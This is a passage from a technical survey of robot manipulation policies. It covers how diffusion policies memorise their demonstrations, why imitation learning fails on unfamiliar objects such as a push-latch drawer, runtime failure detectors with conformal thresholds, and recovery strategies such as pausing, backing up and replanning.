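Even with the right cues, a policy may be able to produce little beyond the motions in its recordings. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and returning the actions recorded with it.

For their test, they recorded 30 demonstrations of a robot grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions on a table, and left a square in the middle empty. After training they placed the cup between recorded positions, moved it gradually through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added objects such as a hammer, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. For each motion that the policy produced, they calculated

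S = 1 − d₁ / d₂,

where d₁ is the average distance from the new motion to the nearest recorded one, and d₂ is the distance between the nearest and the second-nearest recorded motions. An exact replay scores 1. A motion halfway between two recordings scores 0.5, which is what a general rule for reaching cups should produce when the cup stands halfway between two recorded positions.

The policy replayed a recorded motion almost exactly in every kind of test. When the images were strange, it fell back on the same one or two recordings. This helps explain why mistakes on unfamiliar objects look confident. The motion is smooth and purposeful because it copies one that a person made for a different situation.

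Replay is also a large part of why these policies work. A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters but is trained on 50–200 demonstrations, far too few to learn a general rule for movement. However, the robot looks again after every chunk of motion and can switch to a better-fitting recording. To test this explanation, He et al. built an explicit lookup table. Like the diffusion policy, it grasped the cup at all the trained positions, but it used 0.34% of the computing time. The table can also output how far the current image is from the nearest stored one, while the diffusion policy outputs only the motion.

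This evidence is limited because it comes from one task and 30 demonstrations, and the score measures resemblance to a recording, not success. In most of the tests with distractions, the replayed motion was the correct one. The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's image. The cup was still at a trained position and the robot had a second camera on its wrist, so the policy may still have had useful information. He et al. also trained small networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A large network trained on 20 examples reproduced those 20 points, but with 100,000 examples it learned the whole outline. Robot policies may also begin to generalize instead of replaying their demonstrations as datasets grow.

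In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found that memorisation also depends on how long a policy is trained. They took 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task, trained one policy on 200 of them and another on a different 200, and compared the two policies' predictions on the remaining 600. The predictions should be similar if both policies have learned the task, and different if each has memorised its own demonstrations. They first converged, then diverged as each policy's actions drifted towards its own training set. This suggests that memorisation is a late stage of training rather than a fixed property of diffusion policies.

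In the late stage of training, prediction error on held-out demonstrations rose most for observations with few similar training examples. Success rates also moved towards the extremes, rising from some starting positions and falling from others. In an invented example, a policy might succeed in 50% of attempts from one starting position and 10% from another, then in 70% and 0% after further training. Average success rises from 30% to 35%, so an engineer who follows only the average will keep the later version, even though the robot can no longer succeed from the harder position, however many times it tries. Sun and colleagues observed the general pattern both in small policies and in π0.5 trained on 65 simulated tasks. They compared split datasets only on the threading task, so it remains unclear how far large VLAs memorise individual motions.

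### A drawer that opens when pushed

Suppose a household robot has learned to open drawers from 500 demonstrations, all on drawers with handles. In each one, a person steers the gripper to the handle, closes it and pulls. The robot now meets a drawer with a smooth front and a push latch. A short press inwards releases a spring, which moves the drawer out far enough for someone to take hold of its edge. The attempt might go like this:

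1. The image shows a wooden front below a counter, which resembles the training images in everything except the missing handle. The policy returns the motion for a drawer at that height, which is to reach for the usual place of the handle.
2. The gripper closes on air, just in front of the wood.
3. The next image shows a closed gripper in front of a shut drawer. In the demonstrations, that view came just before a pull, so the policy returns a pull.
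4. The arm moves back and the drawer stays shut. If the policy receives only the current image, the robot starts again from the beginning. If it also receives a history, the policy may simply repeat its last movement.

Shortcuts and memorisation can explain why the policy reaches for a handle that isn't there, and accumulated error can explain why it pulls on nothing. But even without these three problems, the policy would not open the drawer. The drawer opens when pressed, and the training data never connected pressing with drawers, so a policy that correctly detected the missing handle would still have no recorded press to reproduce.

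A model's general knowledge doesn't necessarily enable it to act correctly on an unfamiliar object. The vision-language model inside a VLA may well be able to describe a push latch, but pressing it in the right place with the right force is a separate ability. RT-2, for example, learned no new motions from its web training.

*ArticuBot* (2025) trained a policy in simulation to open many kinds of cabinets and drawers. In one test on a real cabinet, the arm reached the limit of its joints partway through the opening. The policy then commanded the gripper downwards, which was the wrong direction, and the force on the arm grew until the arm's limits, rather than the policy, made it stop.

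### Why training doesn't favour stopping, exploring or doubting

Many policies learn from demonstrations, such as the 500 described earlier, by maximising the probability of the recorded actions. Each recorded decision therefore adds −log p(recorded action | observation) to the loss. For an ordinary drawer with a handle, where the recorded action is a pull, a cautious policy might give pulling a probability of 0.9 and pausing to check a probability of 0.1. The loss for that decision is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Raising the probability of pulling to 1 would reduce this loss to zero, so gradient updates remove the caution. The loss has no term for the drawer with the push latch or any other unrecorded situation.

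In the demonstrations, the robot stops mostly at the end of a task. A policy can learn from them to stop when a drawer looks open, but not when a drawer won't open, because the demonstrations include no such case.

Exploration is missing for a similar reason. The demonstrator knew how each drawer worked and never had to press one to find out. If the policy produced a test press, it would count as an error, because training compares each action with the recorded action for the same observation. The loss would be the same even if the press revealed a latch and made the next ten steps succeed.

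A learned policy's output has no obvious place to express doubt. A policy trained to minimise squared error returns one number per joint, with no measure of confidence. A diffusion policy can return a different motion each time it runs, but this variety reflects the variety in its training data. If every demonstrator pulled, every motion it samples may be a pull, even on an unfamiliar drawer.

Other objectives do reward finding out. *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* trains its policy by reinforcement learning with a reward for information. The software starts with 200 guesses about how a part moves. After each movement, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the motion well. The robot earns a reward for opening the object and a smaller one for every reduction in uncertainty:

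information reward = H(before the movement) − H(after the movement).

If the robot believes a hinge and a slide are equally likely, its uncertainty about the joint type is one bit. The reward is the reduction in uncertainty, so a tug that reveals the joint type earns one bit, and standing still afterward earns nothing more. This policy opened 61.7% of the paper's deceptive doors and drawers, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier method and 32.4% for a learned policy without such a belief.

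A robot rewarded for exploring would probably still fail on a drawer with a push latch, because its guesses include hinged, sliding and fixed joints but no latches. If it pulled the drawer and nothing moved, it would take that as evidence that the front is fixed. Rewarding exploration makes a robot test the possibilities it can represent, but someone still has to supply them.

*Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2026) reports a related result using explicit estimation instead of reinforcement learning. A neural network predicts how a door will move and how uncertain that prediction is, and force measurements then shift the estimate to the next most likely motion. This let a robot open a sliding door whose appearance was ambiguous. Reasoning systems can also search. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes how a system called AMP1, unable to find an object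 in any camera view, moves larger objects aside one at a time and looks again after each. Robots can therefore explore and change strategy, but copying successful demonstrations doesn't train them to do so.

### Would broader data remove the causes?

The objection that these problems only occur with small or badly collected datasets is strong for some of the causes and weak for others. On this view, a robot with enough varied experience would rarely meet an unfamiliar object, and it would have seen plenty of push latches.

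The case for more data is strongest for accumulating errors, provided that the new data contain deviations and corrections. In Bagnell's example, more recordings of perfect driving never fixed the car's errors. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behavioural cloning avoids severe accumulation when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes getting that spread with little extra effort by adding random noise of a fixed size to the demonstrator's actions during recording. The data then include recoveries from small errors, and in theory nobody has to collect corrections for the policy's own mistakes. *ArticuBot* recovers from some failed grasps partly because its large simulated dataset includes common failures.

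Whether a policy learns a shortcut depends more on how its training data is arranged than on how much there is. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two tasks, each recorded from its own camera position, and then swapped the camera positions. The robot succeeded in 20% of attempts and often performed the task that had been recorded from the current camera position instead of the one requested. Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Generating artificial images of each task from the other viewpoint instead raised success from 20% to 55% without new recordings.

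But more variety can hurt when each task appears in only one setting. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint. A small VLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a task. A company that collects data from ten thousand homes could have the same problem if each home contributes only a few tasks.

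Changes to the training method can help too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to predict features of the future that stay the same when a scene's visual style changes. The policy succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, 11.4 percentage points above the best competing method.

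Denser data should also weaken memorisation, as the star experiment suggests. Sun and colleagues used a generative model to produce extra training pairs of images and actions, which preserved rare successes during long training without lowering average success. But household objects are very unevenly distributed. A dataset can contain many examples of mugs and handles but only three push latches, and memorisation sets in first where examples are sparse.

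Whether more demonstrations would help with a missing affordance depends on whether the camera can show the difference. Fifty demonstrations of pressing smooth drawer fronts might well solve the example above, since the missing handle is visible. They would not help with a drawer that has an ordinary handle and a hidden child lock, because the robot can discover the lock only by trying to open the drawer, as with the microwave in *AdaManip*. *AdaManip* also includes bottles that need a further turn after a failed lift, and parts that could be either buttons to push or knobs to rotate. Demonstrations on such objects teach a form of exploration, but only for the alternatives they contain.

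Demonstrations could also teach a policy to stop. An operator could pull on a stuck drawer, let go and move the arm back, and the policy would learn to do the same in similar failures. But nobody can record every failure. Bagnell's objection to collecting data for all possible road conditions also applies to kitchens, because there are far too many possible images. Broader data will make unfamiliar drawers rarer, but when a policy trained only to copy encounters one, it will still output whatever motion its training happens to produce for that image.

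## How can a robot tell that it is failing?

A robot can retry a grasp, switch to another plan or call for help only if something interrupts what it is doing. The policy rarely does this itself, as the push-latch drawer example showed, so separate software, called a runtime monitor or failure detector, has to check the attempt as it unfolds and raise an alarm. Some methods correct the policy continuously instead, but they risk disturbing attempts that were going well. The alarm also has to come early enough. A late alarm wastes a few seconds at a stuck drawer, but it can't save a glass that has already fallen off the counter.

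Researchers describe a monitor by its detection rate (the share of failed attempts in which it raises an alarm), its false-alarm rate (the share of successful attempts in which it raises one) and its delay. Some papers combine the two rates into balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of successful attempts with no alarm, so random guessing scores 50%.

### Why an unusual view is not enough

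An alarm that goes off only when the cameras show something unlike the training data will miss some failures, because robots also fail in familiar scenes. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks from its own training set with unaltered images, and it failed in 43 of 100 attempts. *EqC* (2026) lists ordinary causes of such failures, including a slipping contact, a blocked view and accumulated control error.

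A detector that looks for unfamiliar observations can raise false alarms, because robots sometimes succeed in unfamiliar scenes. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained to make two simulated mobile robots close a box together. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but three detectors that compared the current observation with familiar ones raised an alarm during every success. With familiar boxes, the same detectors raised no alarm in at least 95% of successes.

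### Unfamiliar observations

Unfamiliarity is still useful evidence, because policies fail more often in scenes unlike their training data. One way to measure it is random network distillation, which needs no examples of failure:

1. Engineers create a neural network with random weights, the target, and freeze it. It turns each observation into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same observation always produces the same list.
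2. They train another network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's numbers for observations from successful attempts.
3. During a new attempt, both networks receive the current observation o. The score is the distance between their outputs, s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖, where f is the predictor and g the target.

The predictor has learned to match the target's outputs on familiar observations, so the distance between the two is small there. The distance is usually larger on an unfamiliar observation, because the target's output is arbitrary and the predictor has had no chance to learn it.

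*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this score in a monitor called FIPER. FIPER's networks receive the policy's image features instead of raw pixels, so the score responds less to differences that the policy's image encoder filters out. FIPER also adds up the scores over a short window, since a policy can often cope with a single strange image.

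Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared nine scores within a framework called FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). The two best in simulation were random network distillation and their own score, which uses a network trained to convert familiar observations into standard random noise. If the network places a new observation far from the centre of that noise, the observation is probably unfamiliar.

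A policy can also have such a score built in. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) retrained navigation policies on their original data with an added penalty that pulls the internal representation of each training image towards a standard normal distribution. The representations of unfamiliar images tend to be farther from that distribution, and the distance is the score. The researchers staged several kinds of failure for a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot, such as a blacked-out camera or a person stepping close in front of it. InFeR detected at least nine out of ten failures of each kind. It also marks the part of the image responsible, which helps the robot choose how to recover. But every trial contained a failure, so the trials provide little evidence about false alarms. The method also requires changing the weights before deployment, whereas random network distillation works with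 a finished policy.

### Disagreement among predicted actions

If a policy that generates chunks of actions from random noise returns very different chunks for the same observation, it may not have learned what to do. But simple variance is a misleading measure of this, because a task often has several good solutions.

Suppose a policy predicts ten positions for a gripper that has to pass an obstacle. If five lie 10 centimetres to the left and five lie 10 centimetres to the right, both routes work, but the variance is 100 square centimetres. If the positions are instead spaced evenly from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, some lead into the obstacle, yet the variance is only 33 square centimetres. Römer and colleagues therefore divide each direction into bins and calculate the entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict which bin a position will fall into. With bins 2 centimetres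 wide, the entropy is 1 bit for the two good routes and 3.3 bits for the scattered positions. FIPER adds up these values over all the steps in a chunk and raises an alarm only if both this score and the unfamiliarity score are too high.

Agreement doesn't mean the policy is right, though. When the robot faces a push latch, all the sampled chunks may be pulls, which keeps the entropy low. Mahato and Ren tested a related measure by shifting OpenVLA's camera image slightly and comparing the resulting actions. The measure ranked a moment shortly before a failure above an earlier moment 49.6% of the time, no better than chance.

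### Plans that keep changing

Robots often carry out only part of each chunk, so successive chunks overlap in time. If one chunk takes the gripper past an obstacle on the left and the next takes it past on the right, the plan has changed, and a robot that alternates between the two may hit the obstacle.

Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel around this observation. At each decision, it samples a batch of chunks and compares it with the previous batch over the period both cover. It compares batches because two single chunks can differ by chance when both routes are good. Sentinel adds up the differences during the attempt and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

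Sampling takes time. When Xu and colleagues ran this check with 256 sampled chunks, it took 1.45 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra sampling by comparing the single chunk the policy produces anyway with the previous one. It combines this difference with the overall size of the commands, since oversized corrections often come before a failure.

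The evidence on ActProbe conflicts. Huang and colleagues tested it on tasks that were absent from its training. Using only the first quarter of each attempt, it rated a failed attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one 71–76% of the time, depending on the policy. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the labelled moment of failure. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, ActProbe caught 14–30% of failures in time on unseen simulated tasks, where random alarms would catch at most 20%. The two studies also used different benchmarks and policies, so the stricter timing is only one possible reason for the conflicting results. The second paper's own detector, VLA-TuG, reads the policy's internal activations and learns from the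 moments before failures. It caught 39–48% of failures in time in simulation but only 26% on a real robot.

Even a perfect consistency check would miss some failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that such checks work well when a robot makes rapid, jerky movements. Measuring how unusual the policy's internal activations are tends to catch more failures when the robot endlessly retries the same action or falls back on a default motion.

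### No progress on the task

The robot at the push-latch drawer may move smoothly and consistently even though the drawer stays shut. A monitor can detect this failure only if it has some information about what the task should achieve.

Sentinel therefore also queries a VLM, which receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the attempt as fine or failing. GPT-4o classified every box-closing attempt as a failure when given a single image, but with video it correctly classified 91% of successes and 77% of failures. A reply took 14 seconds on average, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable for a stalled robot but not for an erratic one. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, the consistency check caught 44% of failures by itself and 93% when combined with the VLM, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage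 points.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recordings of finished attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. The models did well when success depended on a visible movement, such as an object ending up in a box. They were close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted, and none scored above 60% on precise assembly. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success, which is a more dangerous mistake for a monitor than a false alarm. Cropping the image to the decisive region raised the best model's score by only 2.3 points. The newest general models were not tested and may do better, but judging an unfinished attempt is probably harder than judging a finished one.

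A robot can also measure its progress without an external VLM. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress from the policy's internal activations, using a linear formula fitted only on successful demonstrations. This runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external model. But learned progress scores can also miss failures. *ReAP* (2026) found that Robometer, a model trained on a large collection of robot recordings, gave fairly high progress scores to some failed attempts.

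### What the monitors caught

Four monitors show how well these signals work in practice. Three check policies that handle objects. The fourth, RAPT (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026), checks a humanoid robot's joint and motion sensors 50 times a second.

| Monitor and source | Robots and tasks | Failures caught | False alarms | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, Agia and colleagues | Real mobile robot pushing a chair, 20 attempts | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | After 9.6 seconds on average |
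| FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues | Four simulated tasks; real two-armed robot folding a towel and cleaning up a spill | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot | Included in balanced accuracy | On average, before a successful attempt would have ended |
| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | Sorting, stacking and pushing in simulation; real robots folding a rope and pushing a chair | 92% | 35% | After 30% of the maximum time |
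| RAPT, Munn and colleagues | Real Unitree G1 humanoid, 78 runs | 56 of 63 | 1 of 15 | Depends on how fast the readings drift; each check takes 1.6 milliseconds |

The table can't be used to rank the monitors because they were tested on different tasks and failures. Sentinel caught all ten failures in its test, but a monitor that misses one failure in four on average would still do that about 6% of the time. FAIL-Detect's figures use whichever score did best in each setting, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which one that would be.

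RAPT differs most from the others because it detects abnormal movement, whether or not the task fails. A network trained on normal movement in simulation predicts an expected value and a normal range for each sensor reading. RAPT raises an alarm if any single reading is far more surprising than those in a short calibration run, or if the readings are too surprising on average. It checks single readings because an average over the whole body can hide a fault in one motor. The researchers caused the 63 abnormal runs with pushes, collisions, extra loads, motor failures and other faults. Three older detectors caught only 26–29% of the same runs.

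### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors reduce the evidence to a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Many use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful attempts alone. For example, an engineer with 50 successful attempts could use them to set a threshold that aims to limit false alarms to at most 10% of future successes.

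1. For each attempt, the software records the highest score reached at any point.
2. It sorts the 50 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the score at position k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where M is the number of attempts, δ is the false-alarm target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

If the next success comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 places among the sorted scores. Only the five places above the 46th score cause a false alarm, so the probability of one is 5/51, or 9.8%. With the 45th score as the threshold, the probability would be 6/51, or 11.8%, which misses the target. Having fewer successes raises the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With ten, the number Agia and colleagues had for the chair, that rate is 1/11, or about 9%.

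A single threshold is crude when a normal grasp scores higher than a normal approach, so FAIL-Detect, FIPER and InFeR can use a threshold that changes during the attempt. They calculate the average score at each moment from some of the calibration attempts, and use the rest to find how far a successful attempt's score may rise above that average.

The guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration attempts. For any one set of 50, there is only about a 57% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 10% or less. Podolinsky and colleagues similarly found that, on familiar tasks, standard conformal thresholds met their false-alarm targets in 57–71% of runs.

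The calculation also doesn't limit missed failures, because it uses only successes and so contains no information about how failures score. A monitor that returned random numbers would meet the 10% false-alarm target but catch only about 10% of failures. To bound missed failures, engineers need examples of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues collected and labelled some, then used a stricter procedure that certifies the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together, with 90% confidence. Depending on the target, the procedure produced no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, because the detector wasn't good enough. In the remaining runs, the detector met both targets on familiar tasks.

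The guarantee may no longer hold at all when conditions change. If a robot moves to a kitchen with different lighting, every score may rise, including those of successful attempts, so a new success's score is no longer equally likely to fall in each of the 51 places. On tasks outside the calibration data, the standard thresholds that Podolinsky and colleagues tested met their false-alarm targets in at most 21% of runs. The team's stricter procedure met them in 40–86% of runs, but without a guarantee.

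Xu and colleagues had the same problem on their real robot. With thresholds from the usual setting, most of their scores flagged nearly all attempts in some altered scenes, including the successful ones. They point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Thresholds from successful attempts in the new setting worked better, but a robot that has just arrived in a new home has no such attempts to draw on. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead trains and calibrates the detector on deliberately altered scenes, which makes it more robust to such changes.

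FIPER's results depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Its 92% detection rate comes from a simple threshold with no guarantee. With a conformal threshold, it detected 72% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of successes, above the targets of 1% to 10%. The tests included unfamiliar scenes, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover.

### The cost of each error

A false alarm stops a robot that would have finished the job, and often calls a person over unnecessarily. A detector may also raise more than one false alarm per attempt. The best detector that Mahato and Ren tested distinguished moments before a failure from earlier ones very well, but it still issued 3.32 warnings per attempt with normal images. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often failed in that setting.

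How seriously to take an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of attempts that fail, Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate

P(failure | alarm) = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

FIPER detects 92% of failures but also raises an alarm in 35% of successful attempts. If half of all attempts fail, 72% of its alarms are correct, but if only one attempt in 20 fails, 12% are. If these rates stay the same as the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

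A missed failure can damage the robot or its surroundings, or leave later steps resting on a false assumption. For example, a robot that wrongly treats a drawer as open may drop cutlery on the floor. Some faults stay hidden for longer. While setting up their humanoid, Munn and colleagues found through RAPT's alarms that the robot's wrist motors had the wrong control settings.

Engineers can usually catch more failures only by accepting more false alarms. In its most sensitive configuration, where either score can trigger an alarm, FIPER caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. A more realistic choice is between its conformal threshold (72% of failures caught, 16% false alarms) and the simpler one (92% and 35%). If ten of every 100 attempts fail, the simpler threshold catches two more failures and causes about 17 more needless stops. It is worth using if a missed failure does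 more harm than eight or nine needless stops. That is likely when the robot carries a pan of hot oil but unlikely when it folds towels, so a household robot may need a different threshold for each task.

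## How can a robot recover during an attempt with its weights fixed?

An alarm helps only if the robot then acts differently. A policy with fixed weights will usually repeat its mistake if it receives almost the same observation as before, so recovery software has to change something else. It can make the robot wait or back up, give it a new plan, pick a different action from the policy's proposals, replace the observation the policy receives, or switch to another behaviour.

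### Waiting, replaying and backing up

The simplest recoveries require no knowledge of what went wrong. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares three on five policies, under all 20 of its runtime changes. After the change, the robot holds still before continuing, replays the actions from a recorded, undisturbed attempt, or returns to its pose from just before the change.

Averaged over the 20 changes, holding still raised success rates by 18.9–28.1 percentage points for four of the five policies but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 15.7 points. Replaying the recording lowered all five policies' success rates by 16.8–40.8 points. Returning to the earlier pose changed four policies' success rates by at most 2.5 points and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 31.6 points. Behind these averages, the effects varied widely between disturbances, as π0.5's success rates show.

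| What happens during the attempt | Robot carries on | Robot holds still first | Robot replays a recording | Robot returns to its earlier pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target moves | 50.4% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.4% |
| An obstacle appears on the path | 21.1% | 91.3% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| The camera moves | 16.3% | 93.1% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| The object drops out of the gripper | 65.3% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
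| Something displaces the arm | 78.3% | 89.4% | 11.9% | 96.3% |

A pause gives the policy no new skill, so it is suspicious that pausing appears to fix every problem. π0.5 never succeeded when the camera was out of place from the start, but it succeeded in 93.1% of attempts when the camera moved partway through and the robot then paused. The most likely explanation is that the camera was back in its usual position by the time the robot resumed.

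The same seems to apply to disturbances that ought to last. When the target stood in a new place from the start, π0.5 succeeded in about 73% of attempts. After a pause it succeeded in 93.8%, close to its normal 93.3%. Across ten of the 20 disturbances, from a camera shift to a reworded instruction, each policy has exactly the same success rate after a pause, as one would expect if the policies were in effect running ordinary attempts with an interruption. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* doesn't specify what happens to the disturbance during the pause, so this is an inference. But the experiment is much better evidence that waiting helps when a disturbance is temporary than that it helps when someone has permanently moved a cup.

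The interruption itself appears to cause OpenVLA-OFT's drop in success. Its success rate after a pause was 46–56% whatever the disturbance. The rate also fell to about 48% in most tests where the researchers only froze its camera images for an eighth of the length of an undisturbed attempt.

Freezing the images during a disturbance had mixed effects on the other policies. When an obstacle appeared, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% of attempts with live images and 50.0% with temporarily frozen ones, so some of its failures seem to come from its reaction to the new image. After an object was dropped, π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of attempts with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones. Hiding a disturbance from the policy can therefore help or harm recovery, depending on whether the robot has to respond to the disturbance.

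Pausing had less impressive results on real robots. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025), one arm reached for a door handle and another put an apple-shaped object in a bowl while people interfered, for example by covering the camera. When an image looked unlike those from normal attempts, the robot paused for four to five seconds. If the images still looked abnormal, the arm moved about two centimetres in a random direction. If that failed too, it started again from a position similar to those that had previously led to success.

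The pause led to success in 3 of 48 uses on the door task and 3 of 37 on the bowl task. Restarting worked in 9 of 42 and 7 of 29 uses, although the robot tried it only after less drastic steps had failed. Many alarms were false, often because of motion blur, so these numbers understate how well each step handles real problems. On the bowl task, the researchers removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, so a pause of four or five seconds would often have ended while the disturbance was still there.

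With all three steps, success under disturbances rose from 0 to 15 of 20 attempts on the door task. On the bowl task it rose from 12 to 15 of 25, which could be chance. The bowl policy succeeded in only 14 of 25 attempts without any disturbance, so a recovery method had little to restore.

Replaying a recorded motion doesn't use the cameras, so it works when only the image or the wording of the instruction has changed and fails when an object has moved. A household robot will rarely have a recording that fits the current layout, though. Returning to an earlier pose helps when the arm has been displaced, but if the target has moved, it only puts the policy back in the situation it was already handling badly.

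### Why a plain retry often fails again

Suppose a household job has seven subtasks and the robot succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, it completes the whole job with probability 0.8⁷, or 21%. Allowing one retry per subtask raises the success rate for each subtask to 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and for the whole job to 0.96⁷, or 75%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. Their VLA had an 80% success rate on single tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator. They then let a general AI model plan longer jobs of 2 to 15 subtasks in different parts of the scene and call the VLA for each step. The planner could retry failed steps, but only 19 of 100 attempts succeeded.

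Retries help so little because many causes of failure are still there when the robot tries again. In 21 of the 81 failed attempts, the main problem was navigation or the position of the robot's base. If the wheels stop too far from the counter, the arm will miss the cup on every retry. Another 17 failures came from planning, such as choosing the wrong target, and the remaining 43 came from handling objects.

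Wang and colleagues kept the VLA's weights fixed and added tools that remove such causes. Before the arm starts work, software finds the target in the camera image, uses the depth reading to calculate how far away it is, and moves the base if the target is hard to reach. Before the robot grasps or places an object, the software can estimate the target's position and the direction its surface faces, then shift the gripper by up to 30 centimetres. The planner also receives a summary of a demonstration and can search earlier camera images, for example to find where a basket last appeared.

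On 100 new attempts with different layouts, success rose from 18% to 49%. On a real robot, it rose from 5 to 13 of 20. Across the 100 attempts the team used during development, failures from bad base positions fell from 11 to 1, and those from empty or misaligned grasps fell from 10 to 3. The robot still dropped objects on the way, put them in the wrong place and knocked things over, because most of the corrections act before or during contact with an object and do little afterwards. Better training can also produce a gain of this size. The strongest trained policy in the comparison, Xiaomi Robotics 1, reached 45% on the same attempts without a planner.

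### Approaching from a different position

A new plan can also be as small as a new route for the gripper. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, address the familiar failure in which an object has moved but the robot still reaches for its old position. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o divides the instruction into stages and names the object that matters in the current one. Other software outlines that object in the image, and a depth camera locates it in three dimensions.
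2. The software divides the space around the robot into small cubes and gives each a cost, V = w₁ × (distance from the target) + w₂ × (closeness to obstacles), where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights for the two terms. Lower costs are better.
3. If the gripper almost stops moving while it is still far from the target, the software assumes that the policy is stuck.
4. The gripper moves back to whichever of its recent positions has the lowest cost.
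5. The software picks several low-cost points nearby. The gripper visits each one, and the policy proposes several action chunks from there. The robot then executes the chunk whose path has the lowest total cost.

Each time the arm moves to a new point, the cameras record it in a different place, which changes the policy's input. This change can be enough to make the policy stop repeating its memorised motion.

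Xu and colleagues tested the method with π0 on four real tasks, such as putting a carrot in a pot, under normal conditions and four kinds of change. Average success rose from 60–64% to 80–87%, depending on the task. On simulated LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, π0.5's success rate rose from 54.0% to 75.7% in one group and from 56.4% to 73.2% in another.

Much of the benefit comes from backing the robot up. When the carrot had been moved, π0 succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts by itself, 13 with the full method, and 8 when the method was used without backing the robot up. Detecting the failure may matter less. When the software intervened at step 30 of every attempt without checking for trouble, the robot succeeded in 12 of 20, nearly as many as with detection. Intervening at step 90 instead reduced this to 9, so the timing may still matter.

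Despite its name, the affordance field measures only distance to the target and to obstacles. It has no information about how an object works, so it can help the gripper reach a drawer but not open it. A robot pulling at the smooth front of a push-latch drawer is close to its target, so the check in the third step would not flag the failure.

### Checking the result before the next step

After ordering a grasp, a planner should check that the gripper is holding something before it orders a placement. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system built around such checks. A general vision-language model with frozen weights divides the job into subgoals, each with a criterion for success, and proposes short movements, such as 12 millimetres forward. Ordinary control software carries out the movements.

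After a grasp, the gripper's measured state can immediately show that the object is gone. In less obvious cases, the model compares new images with the criterion. The system then moves on, repeats the subgoal or replans the rest of the job. Meanwhile, a background process watches for events such as a grasp on the wrong object and can cancel queued movements.

Li and colleagues found that removing replanning lowered MotorMind's success rate on undisturbed LIBERO-PRO tasks from 66.7% to 36.7%. Removing the separate check of outcomes lowered it only to 60.0%. On a real arm, the system completed 92% of 60 attempts in which a person moved or replaced the object partway through.

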